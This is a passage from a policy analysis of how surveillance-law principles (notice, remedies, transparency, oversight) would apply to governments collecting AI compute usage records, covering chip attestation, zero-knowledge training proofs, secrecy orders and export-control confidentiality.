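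1. The regulator and the company agree on a program that measures how much work the chip does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests counting clock cycles, for example.
2. The enclave runs the program and works out the answer.
3. The chip signs the answer, together with a fingerprint of the program and a random number that the regulator has just sent.
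4. The regulator checks the signature. The fingerprint shows that the agreed program produced the answer, and the random number shows that the answer is not an old one.

With yes-or-no reporting, the regulator does not see the customer's code or data, but an answer from one chip is almost useless for enforcing a threshold on training runs. At full speed, an H100 would need about 317 years to perform the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Ten thousand of them could do it in 12 days, and "no" would be the correct reading on every chip. Somebody has to add up the chips' totals and know which chips worked on the same job. A cloud provider that does this learns little that its bills do not already show, but a government agency that does it receives detailed usage records.

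The signature is also only as reliable as the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that manufacturers have favoured enclaves that barely slow the chip down, even when this makes them less resistant to physical attacks. This matters little when a student rents a chip in a distant data centre, but it is a serious problem when a regulator wants to check chips that a company owns and can physically access.

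Better hardware would not settle what to measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and running a model may become harder to tell apart as developers use more compute after the initial training. It also describes a proposed chip design that could prove certain operations did not take place, but the wider framework is at an early stage.

### A cryptographic proof

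A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a claim is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For a training run, it could work like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, which is a short code that fixes its data and starting model without revealing them.
2. It trains the model and expresses the training as a very long list of equations.
3. Its computers produce a proof that the hidden values satisfy those equations.
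4. The regulator checks the proof against the commitment.

The regulator does not have to trust the developer's chips and can check the proof quickly, but producing the proof is slow. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which adjusts a small part of an existing language model, took 16.8 seconds to prove each step in one configuration. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. A laptop could check the final 4.1-megabyte proof in 0.18 seconds.

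Proving that a developer trained a whole model correctly takes far longer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that took 882 seconds to prove each training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition model. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years to prove. *zkLLMPoT* avoids this by certifying the result of training with a single pass of data through the model, however many steps the training took. This makes proofs practical for much larger models, but they seem less useful for enforcing a compute threshold, because the regulator would not learn how much computing the developer had used.

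A proof about one training run cannot show that the developer did not carry out another. To prove that "no run above the threshold took place", the developer would have to account for all its chips' time, and the regulator would have to know how many chips the developer had. A method that reveals almost nothing about the training might therefore still depend on an inventory of hardware.

### Is the answer protected information?

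The definition in Necessary and Proportionate's May 2014 text sets no minimum amount of information, so even a yes-or-no answer can count if it "arises from" a person's communications. If the nurse's session records are protected, a statement that she did not train a large model is probably protected too, because the provider derived it from those records. The statement also confirms that she is a customer. A large company's total compute is probably not protected, and neither is a statement that the company passed the threshold. In both cases, reducing the record to a yes-or-no answer does not change whether it is protected.

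An anonymous total, such as "twelve customers passed the threshold", is different because it reveals almost nothing about any of the 10,000 customers whose records it comes from. The Necessary and Proportionate principles call on states to publish the number of people they put under surveillance, so the principles can't be meant to protect every figure calculated from private communications.

Even when the answer is not protected, producing it may count as surveillance, because the principles define surveillance to include "analysing" protected information. The drafters were responding to some officials' claim, after the Snowden leaks, that nobody's privacy suffered if computers collected or scanned messages and no human looked at them. In their legal analysis, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and ARTICLE 19 answer this claim with *S and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), a case about DNA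 samples from people who had been arrested but not convicted. The European Court of Human Rights held that merely storing personal data affects private life, whatever the authorities do with it later.

They also cite a closer parallel, *Scarlet Extended v. SABAM*. Copyright holders wanted an internet provider to install a filter that would detect illegal file-sharing. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this out because the provider would have had to monitor its customers' communications in real time. A compulsory classifier would work similarly, since a private company would examine everyone's activity to find a few cases. However, the filter would have examined what people sent each other, which is much more intrusive than measuring a chip's temperature.

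A provider that classifies jobs for its own reasons is not carrying out state surveillance. If a law requires the classification, the state is responsible for it and may also breach the principles' ban on making companies build monitoring tools into their systems.

American constitutional law is more favourable to yes-or-no tests. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that letting a trained dog sniff a car during a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because the dog could reveal only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. The Court contrasted this with a thermal camera, which could also detect lawful activity inside a home. Training a large model is normally lawful, so a test for whether a compute threshold was crossed is more like the camera. Justice Souter's dissent pointed out that trained dogs make mistakes, and a classifier can make them too.

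### What a smaller disclosure changes

Reporting only a yes-or-no answer cannot by itself take a scheme outside the principles, but it can make the intrusion much less serious. A single yes or no about a customer's compute is far less sensitive than three months of login times, and that lower sensitivity counts in the state's favour under the proportionality principle. The state could also more easily show that it had chosen the least invasive technique and would not keep excess information.

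These benefits depend on the question. "Did this customer train a model on leaked documents?" also has a yes-or-no answer, and it could expose a journalist's source. Officials could also learn more by asking repeatedly. If they could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers could narrow a customer's total to about a thousandth of the original range. The law would therefore need to fix the question and limit how often officials could ask it.

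The July 2013 text of Necessary and Proportionate included a lighter test, which the 2014 revision removed. An anonymous count for research would probably have qualified for that test, but a list of flagged customers would not have.

Under the necessity principle, reliable yes-or-no methods would also make it harder for a regulator to justify collecting everyone's session histories.

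## Who would have to be told, and what could they do about it?

A cloud provider can hand over a customer's billing history without the customer noticing, and customers can't challenge a request they don't know about. Principle 8 therefore requires the state to notify the people it puts under surveillance, and Principle 13 requires it to offer remedies when the surveillance was illegal.

### What notice must contain, and when it can wait

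Under Necessary and Proportionate's May 2014 text, people must receive enough time and information to challenge the decision to authorize surveillance or seek another remedy. They should also have access to the materials that officials gave the judge. When a provider already holds the records, people normally need to be notified before it hands them over, because a later challenge cannot undo what officials have already learned from them.

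The state may delay notice only if it meets three conditions:

1. Notice would seriously jeopardise the purpose of the surveillance, or there is an imminent danger to human life.
2. A judge has authorised the delay.
3. The state notifies the person as soon as the judge decides that the risk has passed.

Necessary and Proportionate's July 2013 text put "or" between the first two conditions, where the final text has "and". Read literally, the change has these effects:

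| Situation | July 2013 | May 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice would ruin the investigation, but no judge has agreed to a delay | Delay allowed | Delay not allowed |
| A judge has agreed, but notice would do no harm | Delay allowed | Delay not allowed |
| Notice would ruin the investigation, and a judge has agreed | Delay allowed until the surveillance ends, at the latest | Delay allowed until the judge decides the risk has passed |

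The "or" was probably a drafting mistake, since there is little point in requiring a judge's permission if officials can do without it. But the 2014 revision also removed the first version's requirement to give notice by the time the surveillance was complete. The final text therefore makes a delay harder to obtain but allows it to last longer.

### Who is the "user"?

The final text promises notice to "those whose communications are being surveilled" and later calls them "the User affected". For compute usage records, these people are often not the account holder:

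| Record | Who should receive notice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An individual's bill | The account holder | Few, since the provider has an email address |
| A company's login history | The employees who logged in, and probably the company | Officials may have only usernames |
| Training data | Everyone whose private messages it contains | Nobody may know who they are |
| The location of a resold chip | The current owner | The manufacturer may know only the first buyer |

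Telling only the company about its login history would not be enough, because the company may have no interest in defending an employee's privacy. The notice could also harm her. If an engineer logged in one night to copy evidence that her employer had skipped a safety test, a notice listing her sessions could reveal to the employer what she had done. Officials should write to her directly and leave her name out of the company's copy.

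Training data is the hardest case. If officials obtained the nurse's dataset of text messages, they would also have to notify her sister, which is easy. But a chatbot company's dataset may contain private messages from millions of people. To notify them all, officials would have to search the messages for names and addresses, which could be more intrusive than the original inspection. Principle 8 has no exception for this. A reasonable compromise would be to announce publicly that officials had examined the dataset and to write to each identifiable person whose messages an official had read, but this would not fully satisfy Principle 8.

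A similar problem arises if the nurse sells her AI chip to a stranger. Location checks will record the buyer's home internet address, while the manufacturer's files may still list the nurse or the shop that sold her the chip. Officials could ask the buyer's internet provider for the buyer's name, but that would be another request for protected information, much like the one in *Benedik*. The chip's software could instead display a notice about location checks to whoever installs it. The buyer would then know about the checks in general, but not about a decision to investigate that particular chip.

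### Notice to a suspected smuggler

In the earlier example, officials wanted three months of login records for a Singaporean company they suspected of working for a Chinese parent. The company could not destroy those records, because the provider holds them and officials could have them preserved. But if it knew about the request, it could wipe its own servers, and its parent could stop logging in from its offices. A judge could therefore reasonably agree to delay telling the company.

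The risk that evidence will be destroyed can justify delaying notice, because a judge has already approved the surveillance by the time notice would be given. That risk never justifies acting without a judge's approval.

Ending the delay is harder. If officials charge the company, there is little left to hide. If they find nothing, they may want to keep the file open in case the company does something suspicious later. In Necessary and Proportionate's legal analysis, EFF and ARTICLE 19 say they gave the decision to a judge because investigations "often stretch indefinitely without any ongoing legitimacy". The judge will again usually hear only the government's side, so the two groups want legislatures to find ways for someone to argue against secrecy.

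The final text also leaves it unclear whether the provider must keep the secret. It says providers should be free to notify people "voluntarily or upon request", with no exception for a judge-approved delay. Taken literally, this would let the provider warn the Singaporean company on the first day. The July 2013 text was more sensible here because it let providers give notice only if the state failed to.

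### Notice of a standing duty to report

Principle 8 requires notice of a decision, along with the materials behind it. A law that made cloud providers report every large customer each month would involve no decision about any particular customer. Providers could easily add a sentence to their terms of service saying that they may report usage to the government, but that would not be notice of a decision, and a customer who read it when signing up could only accept it or go elsewhere.

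The customer might try to challenge the law itself. In *Klass v. Germany*, the European Court of Human Rights allowed people to complain about a secret surveillance law without proving that anyone had used it against them. American courts are less willing to hear such cases. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government would certainly intercept their communications.

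A provider could solve much of this by sending customers a copy of each report about them. A provider with 500 customers above the threshold would send 6,000 copies a year, and it already sends these customers bills. The copies would not warn smugglers that officials suspected them, because every customer above the threshold would receive one. They would also let customers correct mistakes, which matters most if the reports come from a classifier, since most of the customers it flags may be innocent. The copies would give customers something specific to challenge, but they would not make the reporting duty proportionate.

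### A sample notice

An adequate notice to the Singaporean company, after a delay, might read:

> On 1 March, Judge Lopez of the federal district court in San Francisco allowed us, the Commerce Department, to obtain records of your cloud account because we suspected that your company had concealed a Chinese parent company to rent advanced AI chips. Your provider gave us the times and internet addresses of every login from 1 December to 28 February, but not your files, project labels or payment details. The judge let us delay this notice because you might have destroyed evidence, and she ended the delay on 30 May. We enclose her order, our application, the evidence we gave her and a copy of the records. She allowed us to remove details that would identify one witness. Only our export investigators may use the records, and we will destroy them by 30 November unless the judge extends that date.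 You have until 31 August to ask the court to cancel the order, exclude the records from any proceeding or award you compensation. You may ask for more time if you need a lawyer. We have written separately to the employees whose logins appear in the records.

Removing the witness's details departs from the text of Principle 8, which provides for access to the supporting materials and contains no exceptions. In this case the main evidence was an email from a former employee, and giving the company an unedited copy could expose that person to retaliation. It seems better to let a judge approve a narrow redaction, although this will make the evidence harder for the company to contest.

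### Notice in European law

In *Klass*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states need not always tell people about secret surveillance, even after it ends. The danger that prompted it might last for years or decades, and telling them could reveal an agency's methods. The Court instead required the surveillance procedure to provide "adequate and equivalent guarantees".

Later judgments gave notice more weight. In *Association for European Integration and Human Rights v. Bulgaria* (2007), the Court wrote that a state should tell people about surveillance as soon as it could do so without jeopardising the surveillance's purpose. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it criticised a system that told people nothing and gave remedies only to those who could prove that officials had intercepted their calls. But in *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the Court held that a remedy against bulk interception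 can be effective without notice, and may sometimes protect people better than one that depends on it. Britain has a tribunal that hears complaints from anyone who believes they are under surveillance, whether or not they have evidence.

Such a tribunal would help with training data, where officials may not know whose messages they hold. It would do less for a cloud customer who has no reason to suspect anything. EFF and ARTICLE 19 reject the reasoning in *Klass* and argue that notice works in practice. They point to Canada, where the authorities must notify the target of a wiretap within 90 days of its end, though a judge can extend this by up to three years at a time. Canada's rule is good evidence that notice is compatible with criminal investigations, but it covers targeted wiretaps, so it is little evidence that notice would work for large datasets.

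EU law is closer to Principle 8. In *Tele2 Sverige*, the case that rejected blanket retention, the EU's Court of Justice also held that authorities who obtain retained communications data must notify the people affected once notice can no longer jeopardise the investigation. The Court reasoned that people need notice to exercise their right to a legal remedy. Unlike Principle 8, the judgment allows officials to notify people only after obtaining the data, and it does not require a judge to decide when notice would no longer jeopardise the investigation. It also concerned phone and internet companies, so it may not cover a firm that only rents out chips.

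### American secrecy orders

The Stored Communications Act does not require American officials to tell customers when they obtain records other than the contents of communications. The provider may tell them unless a court issues a secrecy order. A judge can issue one if there is reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee, or harm the investigation in certain other ways. The Act sets no maximum length for these orders. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, told the House that Justice Department policy limits them to three years, but that the department can ignore its policy at will.

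On 31 August 2026 the House passed the NDO Fairness Act, a bipartisan bill to restrict these orders, whose text and debate appear in the Congressional Record (2026). It had passed the bill twice before, and the earlier versions did not become law. The bill covers remote computing services, so it would apply to providers that rent AI chips to the public. It would make several changes:

- An order could last at most 90 days, or a year in cases of child sexual exploitation. Judges could grant any number of extensions of up to 90 days each.
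- The judge would have to read the underlying request and usually explain in writing, with specific facts, why notice was likely to cause harm.
- The judge would have to consider narrower options, such as telling someone within the customer's organisation or its lawyer.
- A provider could challenge the order, and would not have to hand over the records for the first 72 hours after filing the challenge, unless the court decided otherwise.
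- Within five business days of the order's expiry, the government would have to send the customer a copy of the request, the name of the court that had imposed secrecy and a reasonably specific description of the inquiry. The customer could then ask for a copy of what the provider had disclosed.

This would bring American practice much closer to Principle 8 but would leave some gaps. The government would have to notify only the "named customer or subscriber", so an engineer who used her employer's account might never hear about the request. The customer would not receive the application the judge approved. The government would have to give notice only when a secrecy order expired, so if officials obtained billing records without asking for secrecy, the customer would not find out unless the provider chose to tell them.

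The debate showed how strongly people can object to secret access to records that contain no messages. Special Counsel Jack Smith had obtained the phone records of members of Congress while investigating the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Raskin described these as the kind of information found on a phone bill. Secrecy orders kept the members from finding out for nearly two years. Scott Fitzgerald, the Republican who sponsored the bill, blamed a judge for accepting "boilerplate" reasons. Raskin thought the secrecy was justified because President Trump had a habit of pressuring witnesses. Both agreed that judges should have to give specific reasons.

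It is unclear how common secrecy orders are. Fitzgerald said they accompanied nearly all the requests Microsoft and Google received in the second half of 2024, including more than 24,000 subpoenas to Google. That may be too high, since a Microsoft executive told Congress in 2021 that his company received secrecy orders with only a quarter to a third of legal demands.

### The remote-access rule and the Cloud Security Act

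Neither of the main American measures on cloud computing seems to give customers a right to notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of its November 2026 rule describes duties to investigate customers, obtain licences and file reports, but no duty to tell customers what the government has learned about them. Customers might guess that something is happening when a data centre asks who owns them. They would find it harder to learn about the reports that accompany exports to the five high-risk countries. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips files these reports, and that may be a company the customers have never dealt with.

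A customer who did find out would have few options. Congress has exempted BIS's export-control functions from the usual law on challenging agency decisions in court. If a data centre wrongly concluded that a start-up had a Chinese parent and refused to serve it, the start-up might have no government decision to challenge. BIS could still add a notice requirement after the comment period.

The Cloud Security Act would let providers report certain foreign customers voluntarily. According to the official record from the U.S. House of Representatives, the sections of the Stored Communications Act that it refers to do not include the one on delayed notice and secrecy orders. The NDO Fairness Act would not cover these voluntary reports, because it applies only when officials seek a warrant, court order or subpoena. If a provider reported the Chinese student in Frankfurt, neither the provider nor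 the government would have to tell her.

### Unlawfully obtained records

Principle 13 would bar courts from using records that officials obtained in breach of the principles, along with any evidence derived from them. If officials secretly took the Singaporean company's login history without going to a judge, and an internet address in it led them to a warehouse of smuggled chips, they could use neither the history nor the chips as evidence. The 2014 revision extended the rule by adding that such information should be "otherwise not considered in any proceeding". This could prevent BIS from relying on the records when deciding whether to grant an export licence, if that decision counts as a proceeding.

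Existing law is less strict than the principles about excluding unlawfully obtained evidence. The drafters' legal analysis presents the American rule against using the "fruit of the poisonous tree" as absolute, but American courts allow exceptions, for example when police reasonably relied on a defective warrant. The rule also mainly enforces the Constitution, so a court will not normally exclude records if officials break only the Stored Communications Act. The European Court of Human Rights does not require exclusion in every case either. In *Khan v. United Kingdom* (2000), it found that a secret recording had violated a suspect's privacy, but that his trial was fair even though the recording was almost the only evidence against him.

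A strict rule could harm AI safety. If a regulator illegally obtained a training-run log showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Principle 13 would stop it from using the log in a proceeding to block the model's release. The regulator could look for independent evidence and make a lawful request, but the log could not be the reason for that request. The Necessary and Proportionate principles accept such harm because officials who can use illegal evidence have less reason to obey the law.

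### Penalties and whistleblowers

The principles also call for "sufficient and significant" civil and criminal penalties, for companies as well as officials. Under American law, a person can claim at least $10,000 from the federal government for a wilful breach of the Stored Communications Act. That sum might matter to the nurse but would hardly deter an agency that wanted the records of a company spending millions on chips. Senators briefly had much better protection under a law they passed after learning of Smith's subpoenas. It let only senators claim what Raskin called a "multimillion-dollar payday", and Congress later overturned it.

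A penalty is useful only if someone discovers the breach, and when a request is secret, that person may well work for the provider. Principle 13 therefore calls for whistleblower protection. EFF and ARTICLE 19 cite a UN expert who considered whistleblowers crucial to "break illegitimate rings of secrecy" inside intelligence agencies. An employee who revealed an illegal request could still be violating a secrecy order. The NDO Fairness Act would let the provider's staff consult a lawyer and tell anyone the court approved, but it has no exception for reporting wrongdoing to an inspector or a journalist.

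### Deletion and long-term data

Once officials have used protected information for its original purpose, Principle 13 requires them to destroy it or return it to the people affected. For compute usage records this effectively means deletion, because returning a copy achieves little if the agency keeps its own. But officials should not delete the records too soon. If they deleted the login records before telling the customer, they would destroy the best evidence of what they had done. The sample notice therefore sets the deletion date three months after the deadline for a challenge.

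Deletion is harder to reconcile with a regulator's wish to follow AI development for many years, and it would be a problem even over a few months. The company that rented 2,000 H100s would take about five months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a regulator that deleted each month's report after reading it would never notice the company crossing that threshold.

The regulator could avoid this by keeping a running total for each large company and deleting the names, login times and internet addresses. The totals are probably not protected information, so Principle 13 would not require the regulator to delete them. To track long-term trends, it could reduce ten years of monthly reports on 500 customers from 60,000 entries to 120 monthly totals, each with a count of customers in several size bands. This would be enough to show whether the largest users were growing faster than the rest.

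The regulator could no longer search old records to answer new questions. If investigators learned in 2032 that someone had secretly trained a dangerous model in 2028 through dozens of small accounts, the monthly totals would not help them find out who it was. The regulator could not order providers to keep the detailed records instead, because Principle 11 forbids that too.

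## What would have to be published, and who would check it?

A customer who receives notice learns about a single request. Voters and legislators also need to know how officials use their powers overall, so Principle 9 calls on states to publish figures, and Principle 10 calls for an independent body to check them.

### The minimum figures

Under Necessary and Proportionate's May 2014 text, a state should publish at least:

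- the specific number of requests approved and rejected
- a breakdown of the requests by service provider, investigating authority, type and purpose
- the specific number of individuals affected by each

Published request counts can show a trend that no official has announced. A footnote to the principles cites Google's reports, in which American requests for user data rose 38%, from 8,888 in 2010 to 12,271 in 2011.

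For compute usage records, the annual table might look like this. The country is imaginary and all the figures are invented:

| Provider | Authority | Type of record | Purpose | Approved | Rejected | Individuals affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Export-control agency | Login history | Suspected evasion of export controls | 14 | 3 | 212 |
| A | Police | Billing record | Suspected fraud | 61 | 9 | 66 |
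| B | Export-control agency | Login history | Suspected evasion of export controls | 8 | 2 | 97 |
| B | Police | Billing record | Suspected fraud | 37 | 4 | 40 |
| C | AI safety regulator | Training-run log | Suspected hiding of a dangerous capability | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Total | | | | 121 | 18 | 438 |

A reader could learn from this that judges approved 121 of the 139 requests, or 87%. Each successful police request affected about one person, but each of the export agency's affected about 14, presumably because a company's login history covers many employees. A legislator might ask whether the agency needed all those names.

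The table would work badly for a standing duty to report. If a law made providers file monthly reports on 500 large customers, the regulator would receive 6,000 reports a year without making any requests. It could truthfully enter zero under "approved" and "rejected". Principle 9 also calls for openness about the "use and scope" of surveillance, so the state should still publish the number of reports, even though the drafters' minimum list does not include it.

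### When a row identifies a company

Suppose everyone in the industry knows that only one developer trains large models with Provider C. Anyone could then work out from the last row that the safety regulator suspected this developer of hiding a dangerous capability. If the developer had trained only one large model that year, the row would also identify the run, and the count of 23 people might indicate the size of the team. If a judge had let the regulator delay notice, the developer could still find out from the table.

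Phone surveillance rarely creates this problem. When the drafters wrote, British authorities made about 500,000 requests a year for communications metadata, so a large phone company's row would have covered thousands of people. But very few companies train the largest AI models, and they often announce which cloud providers they use.

Leaving out the last row would not help, because a reader could recover it by subtraction:

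121 − 14 − 61 − 8 − 37 = 1.

The US Commerce Department has used similar reasoning to keep the names of export licence holders secret. In *Lessner* (1987), its lawyers argued that the names could reveal competitively significant facts when combined with other available information.

The principles do not protect trade secrets, so a company's embarrassment is not a good reason under them to withhold the row. The risk to an investigation is a better reason. The 23 employees also have an interest in keeping the row private, since colleagues and journalists might guess who they were.

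### Delay, ranges and confidential disclosure

Principle 9 sets no deadline for publication, so a state could publish the last row three years late without breaching it. By then the investigation would probably be over and the model out of date. But if the law came up for renewal after two years, legislators would have to vote without those figures.

Publishing ranges hides the company sooner. If the state gave the number of approved requests in each row as a range but kept the exact total, the five rows would read 10–19, 60–69, 0–9, 30–39 and 0–9. Any number of requests to Provider C from zero to nine would be consistent with the total of 121. The state would also need ranges in the other columns. It would have to list every possible combination of provider, authority, type and purpose, because the presence of the last row suggests that somebody made a request.

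Publishing ranges does not fully satisfy the final text, which calls twice for a "specific number". The July 2013 text called only for "the number" of requests. The drafters may have added "specific" because the US government had agreed in January 2014 to let companies report secret national security demands in ranges. Necessary and Proportionate's legal analysis says that "opaque, meaningless statistics" are not enough.

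A third option is to give the exact table only to an independent overseer. EU law already does something similar with trade secrets. In *CK v. Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a company did not want to explain an automated credit assessment because the explanation might reveal its methods. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company had to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much the customer could see. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) discusses this approach for AI companies. The approach protects the company well, but giving the table to an overseer is not publication, so it cannot satisfy Principle 9 by itself.

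The state would probably do best to publish exact totals and a breakdown in ranges every year, give the overseer the full table immediately, and publish the exact breakdown a few years later. This seems compatible with the wording of the text, which sets no deadline, as long as the state eventually publishes the exact figures.

### What cloud providers publish

Google, Microsoft and Amazon already publish regular reports on government requests for data. Google and Microsoft count requests about business customers separately, and both say they try to send officials to the customer first. Requests about business customers make up a very small share of Microsoft's total. Amazon reports whether a request has led it to give the US government any content that business or government customers store outside the United States.

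These reports are useful but don't show how often officials seek compute usage records. They don't separate customers who rent AI chips from those who store email, and Amazon's statement about foreign data covers content but not bills. They also count legal demands, so a routine monthly filing to a regulator might not appear in them.

American law limits how precisely providers can report national security demands. Under a 2015 statute, the narrowest range available is 0–99, so a provider that received one demand would have to report the same range as one that received 99. That range covers all such demands over a year, and the company must wait another year before publishing it. Twitter wanted to publish exact figures, but in 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the government's refusal, accepting that the numbers could help foreign adversaries understand American surveillance.

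This conflicts with Principle 9, under which states should not interfere when providers publish records of requests. The principle makes no exception for small numbers. A provider could therefore publish the last row of the sample table even if the state had good reasons to delay it.

### Confidentiality in export-control law

The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires the Commerce Department to withhold export-control information it obtains through licence applications, reporting and record-keeping duties, or investigations, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. The monthly reports on chip shipments to the five high-risk countries would probably fall under this rule.

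FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) reports that a judge enforced the rule in April, allowing the department to withhold proposals to add foreign companies to its export blacklist. However, BIS publishes annual totals of licence applications approved and denied, so the rule evidently allows aggregate figures.

The same section is much less strict about sharing inside government. Officials who obtain information relevant to enforcement must pass it to other agencies with enforcement duties, subject to protections for sources and methods. They may also share it, case by case, with agencies that have no such duties. The principles call for nearly the opposite, which is to limit the records to a few officials and publish the statistics.

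Congress requires more disclosure about arms exports. The equivalent arms-export rule, eCFR's *§ 120.21 Disclosure of information*, also keeps licence applications confidential but makes an exception for the countries, types and quantities involved. Under the Arms Export Control Act, officials must not withhold these unless the President determines that releasing them would harm the national interest. A similar rule for AI chips could let the public see how many went to Malaysia, though the figure would identify the buyer if there were only one.

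### Confidentiality under the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act limits what officials may collect as well as what they may disclose. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They must also protect trade secrets, including source code. The limits on collection and retention fit the principles on necessity and deletion quite well.

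*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission will investigate developers of general-purpose models. A developer that faces a fine can have named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts examine the unredacted file, but they may not show it to the developer. The Commission may disclose a business secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first give the company at least a week to object.

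Neither text requires the Commission to publish how many requests it makes. The regulation also lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logs of its access to a model, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a developer that could see the tests might prepare for them. But only the Commission's own records would then show what its officials had examined, which makes an independent check more important.

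### Secret operations and secret law

Some secrecy is easy to defend. Details of a training run could help competitors, and a list of which data centres hold which models could help someone steal the weights. If smugglers knew exactly what made a provider's software flag a customer, they could avoid being flagged. These are good reasons to withhold a chip inventory or a classifier's cut-offs, but much weaker reasons to withhold annual counts of requests, which contain none of this information.

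A company's claim of commercial secrecy also needs evidence. FOIA Advisor summarises a case in which *The Washington Post* sought crash reports that carmakers had filed with the US road safety regulator. In March 2026 a judge let the regulator withhold some of Tesla's information but found that the regulator had wrongly redacted information from other manufacturers. The decision depended on how each company treated its own data, not on industry-wide practice.

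EFF and ARTICLE 19 accept in their legal analysis that "some operational matters may have to remain secret". But they insist the public must be able to judge whether officials use their powers properly. They argue that if the workings of the law are also secret, intelligence agencies become "lawmakers unto themselves".

BIS was right to publish the threshold in the American remote-access rule. Anyone can work out that about 760 H100s would exceed it, so an evader could rent 700 to stay below it. But without a published figure, honest data centres would not know when they needed a licence.

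The US government has been much more secretive about its framework for testing advanced AI models before release. The framework is officially voluntary and concerns models, so Principle 9 does not directly apply. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the threshold determining which models it covers was classified, and that officials would share it with developers "as appropriate". The framework was not classified, but the White House would not publish it. According to Semafor, some in the industry feared that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for reviews because they knew too little about the rules.

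Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents and then sued. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that officials are applying the framework "in secret, pursuant to unknown legal authorities". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the government had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

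Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter, which covered four agencies or departments, including BIS. The government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total:

- The framework, which is seven pages long. The government relied partly on an exemption for national security, which applies only to classified information, so it may have classified some or all of the document since August.
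- A draft executive order, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority.
- 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" who could use a model before its release. The government said these names came from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the trusted partners, since hackers might target them to reach an unreleased model. There is least reason to keep the legal authority secret, because a government's power to act is not an operational detail. The customer lists show that officials can obtain records about AI companies' customers without the public knowing how many people those records cover. Most of these customers may be businesses, in which case the lists would contain little protected information.

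Freedom of information requests are a poor substitute for routine publication, even when the government cooperates. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the US request backlog reached a record high in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer even simple requests.

### An independent overseer

The body that Principle 10 describes would have access to all potentially relevant information about the state's actions, including secret material where appropriate. It would assess whether officials were using their powers legitimately, check that the published figures were complete and accurate, and issue regular reports. It would also rule publicly on whether the state's actions were lawful and complied with the principles. Principle 10 does not require that the body be able to stop a programme or punish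 anyone.

The overseer could check the sample table by comparing the regulator's figures with the judges' orders and the providers' records. It might find that officials had counted accounts instead of people, so the 23 individuals in the last row should have been 60. It could then announce the regulator's undercount without naming the company.

Independence does not guarantee useful reports. The Necessary and Proportionate principles cite Britain's Interception of Communications Commissioner as an example of an independent overseer, but say the Commissioner published too little detail for anyone to scrutinise the purpose and extent of officials' requests.

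Oversight of American export-control data only partly meets Principle 10. The law does not allow Commerce to withhold information from Congress or its investigative arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Either the chair or the senior minority member of a relevant committee can request it, so a president's allies cannot easily block access. But the committee may not publish confidential submissions unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest, and the GAO may not publish them or identify individuals. Principle 10 requires an independent body in addition to oversight by another branch of government, so Congress and the GAO are not enough. Commerce's inspector general can audit BIS, but works within the same department. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is closer to what the principle requires, but it covers counterterrorism, and it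 lost its quorum in January 2025 after President Trump removed three members. None of these bodies has a clear duty to rule publicly on whether BIS uses cloud customers' records lawfully.
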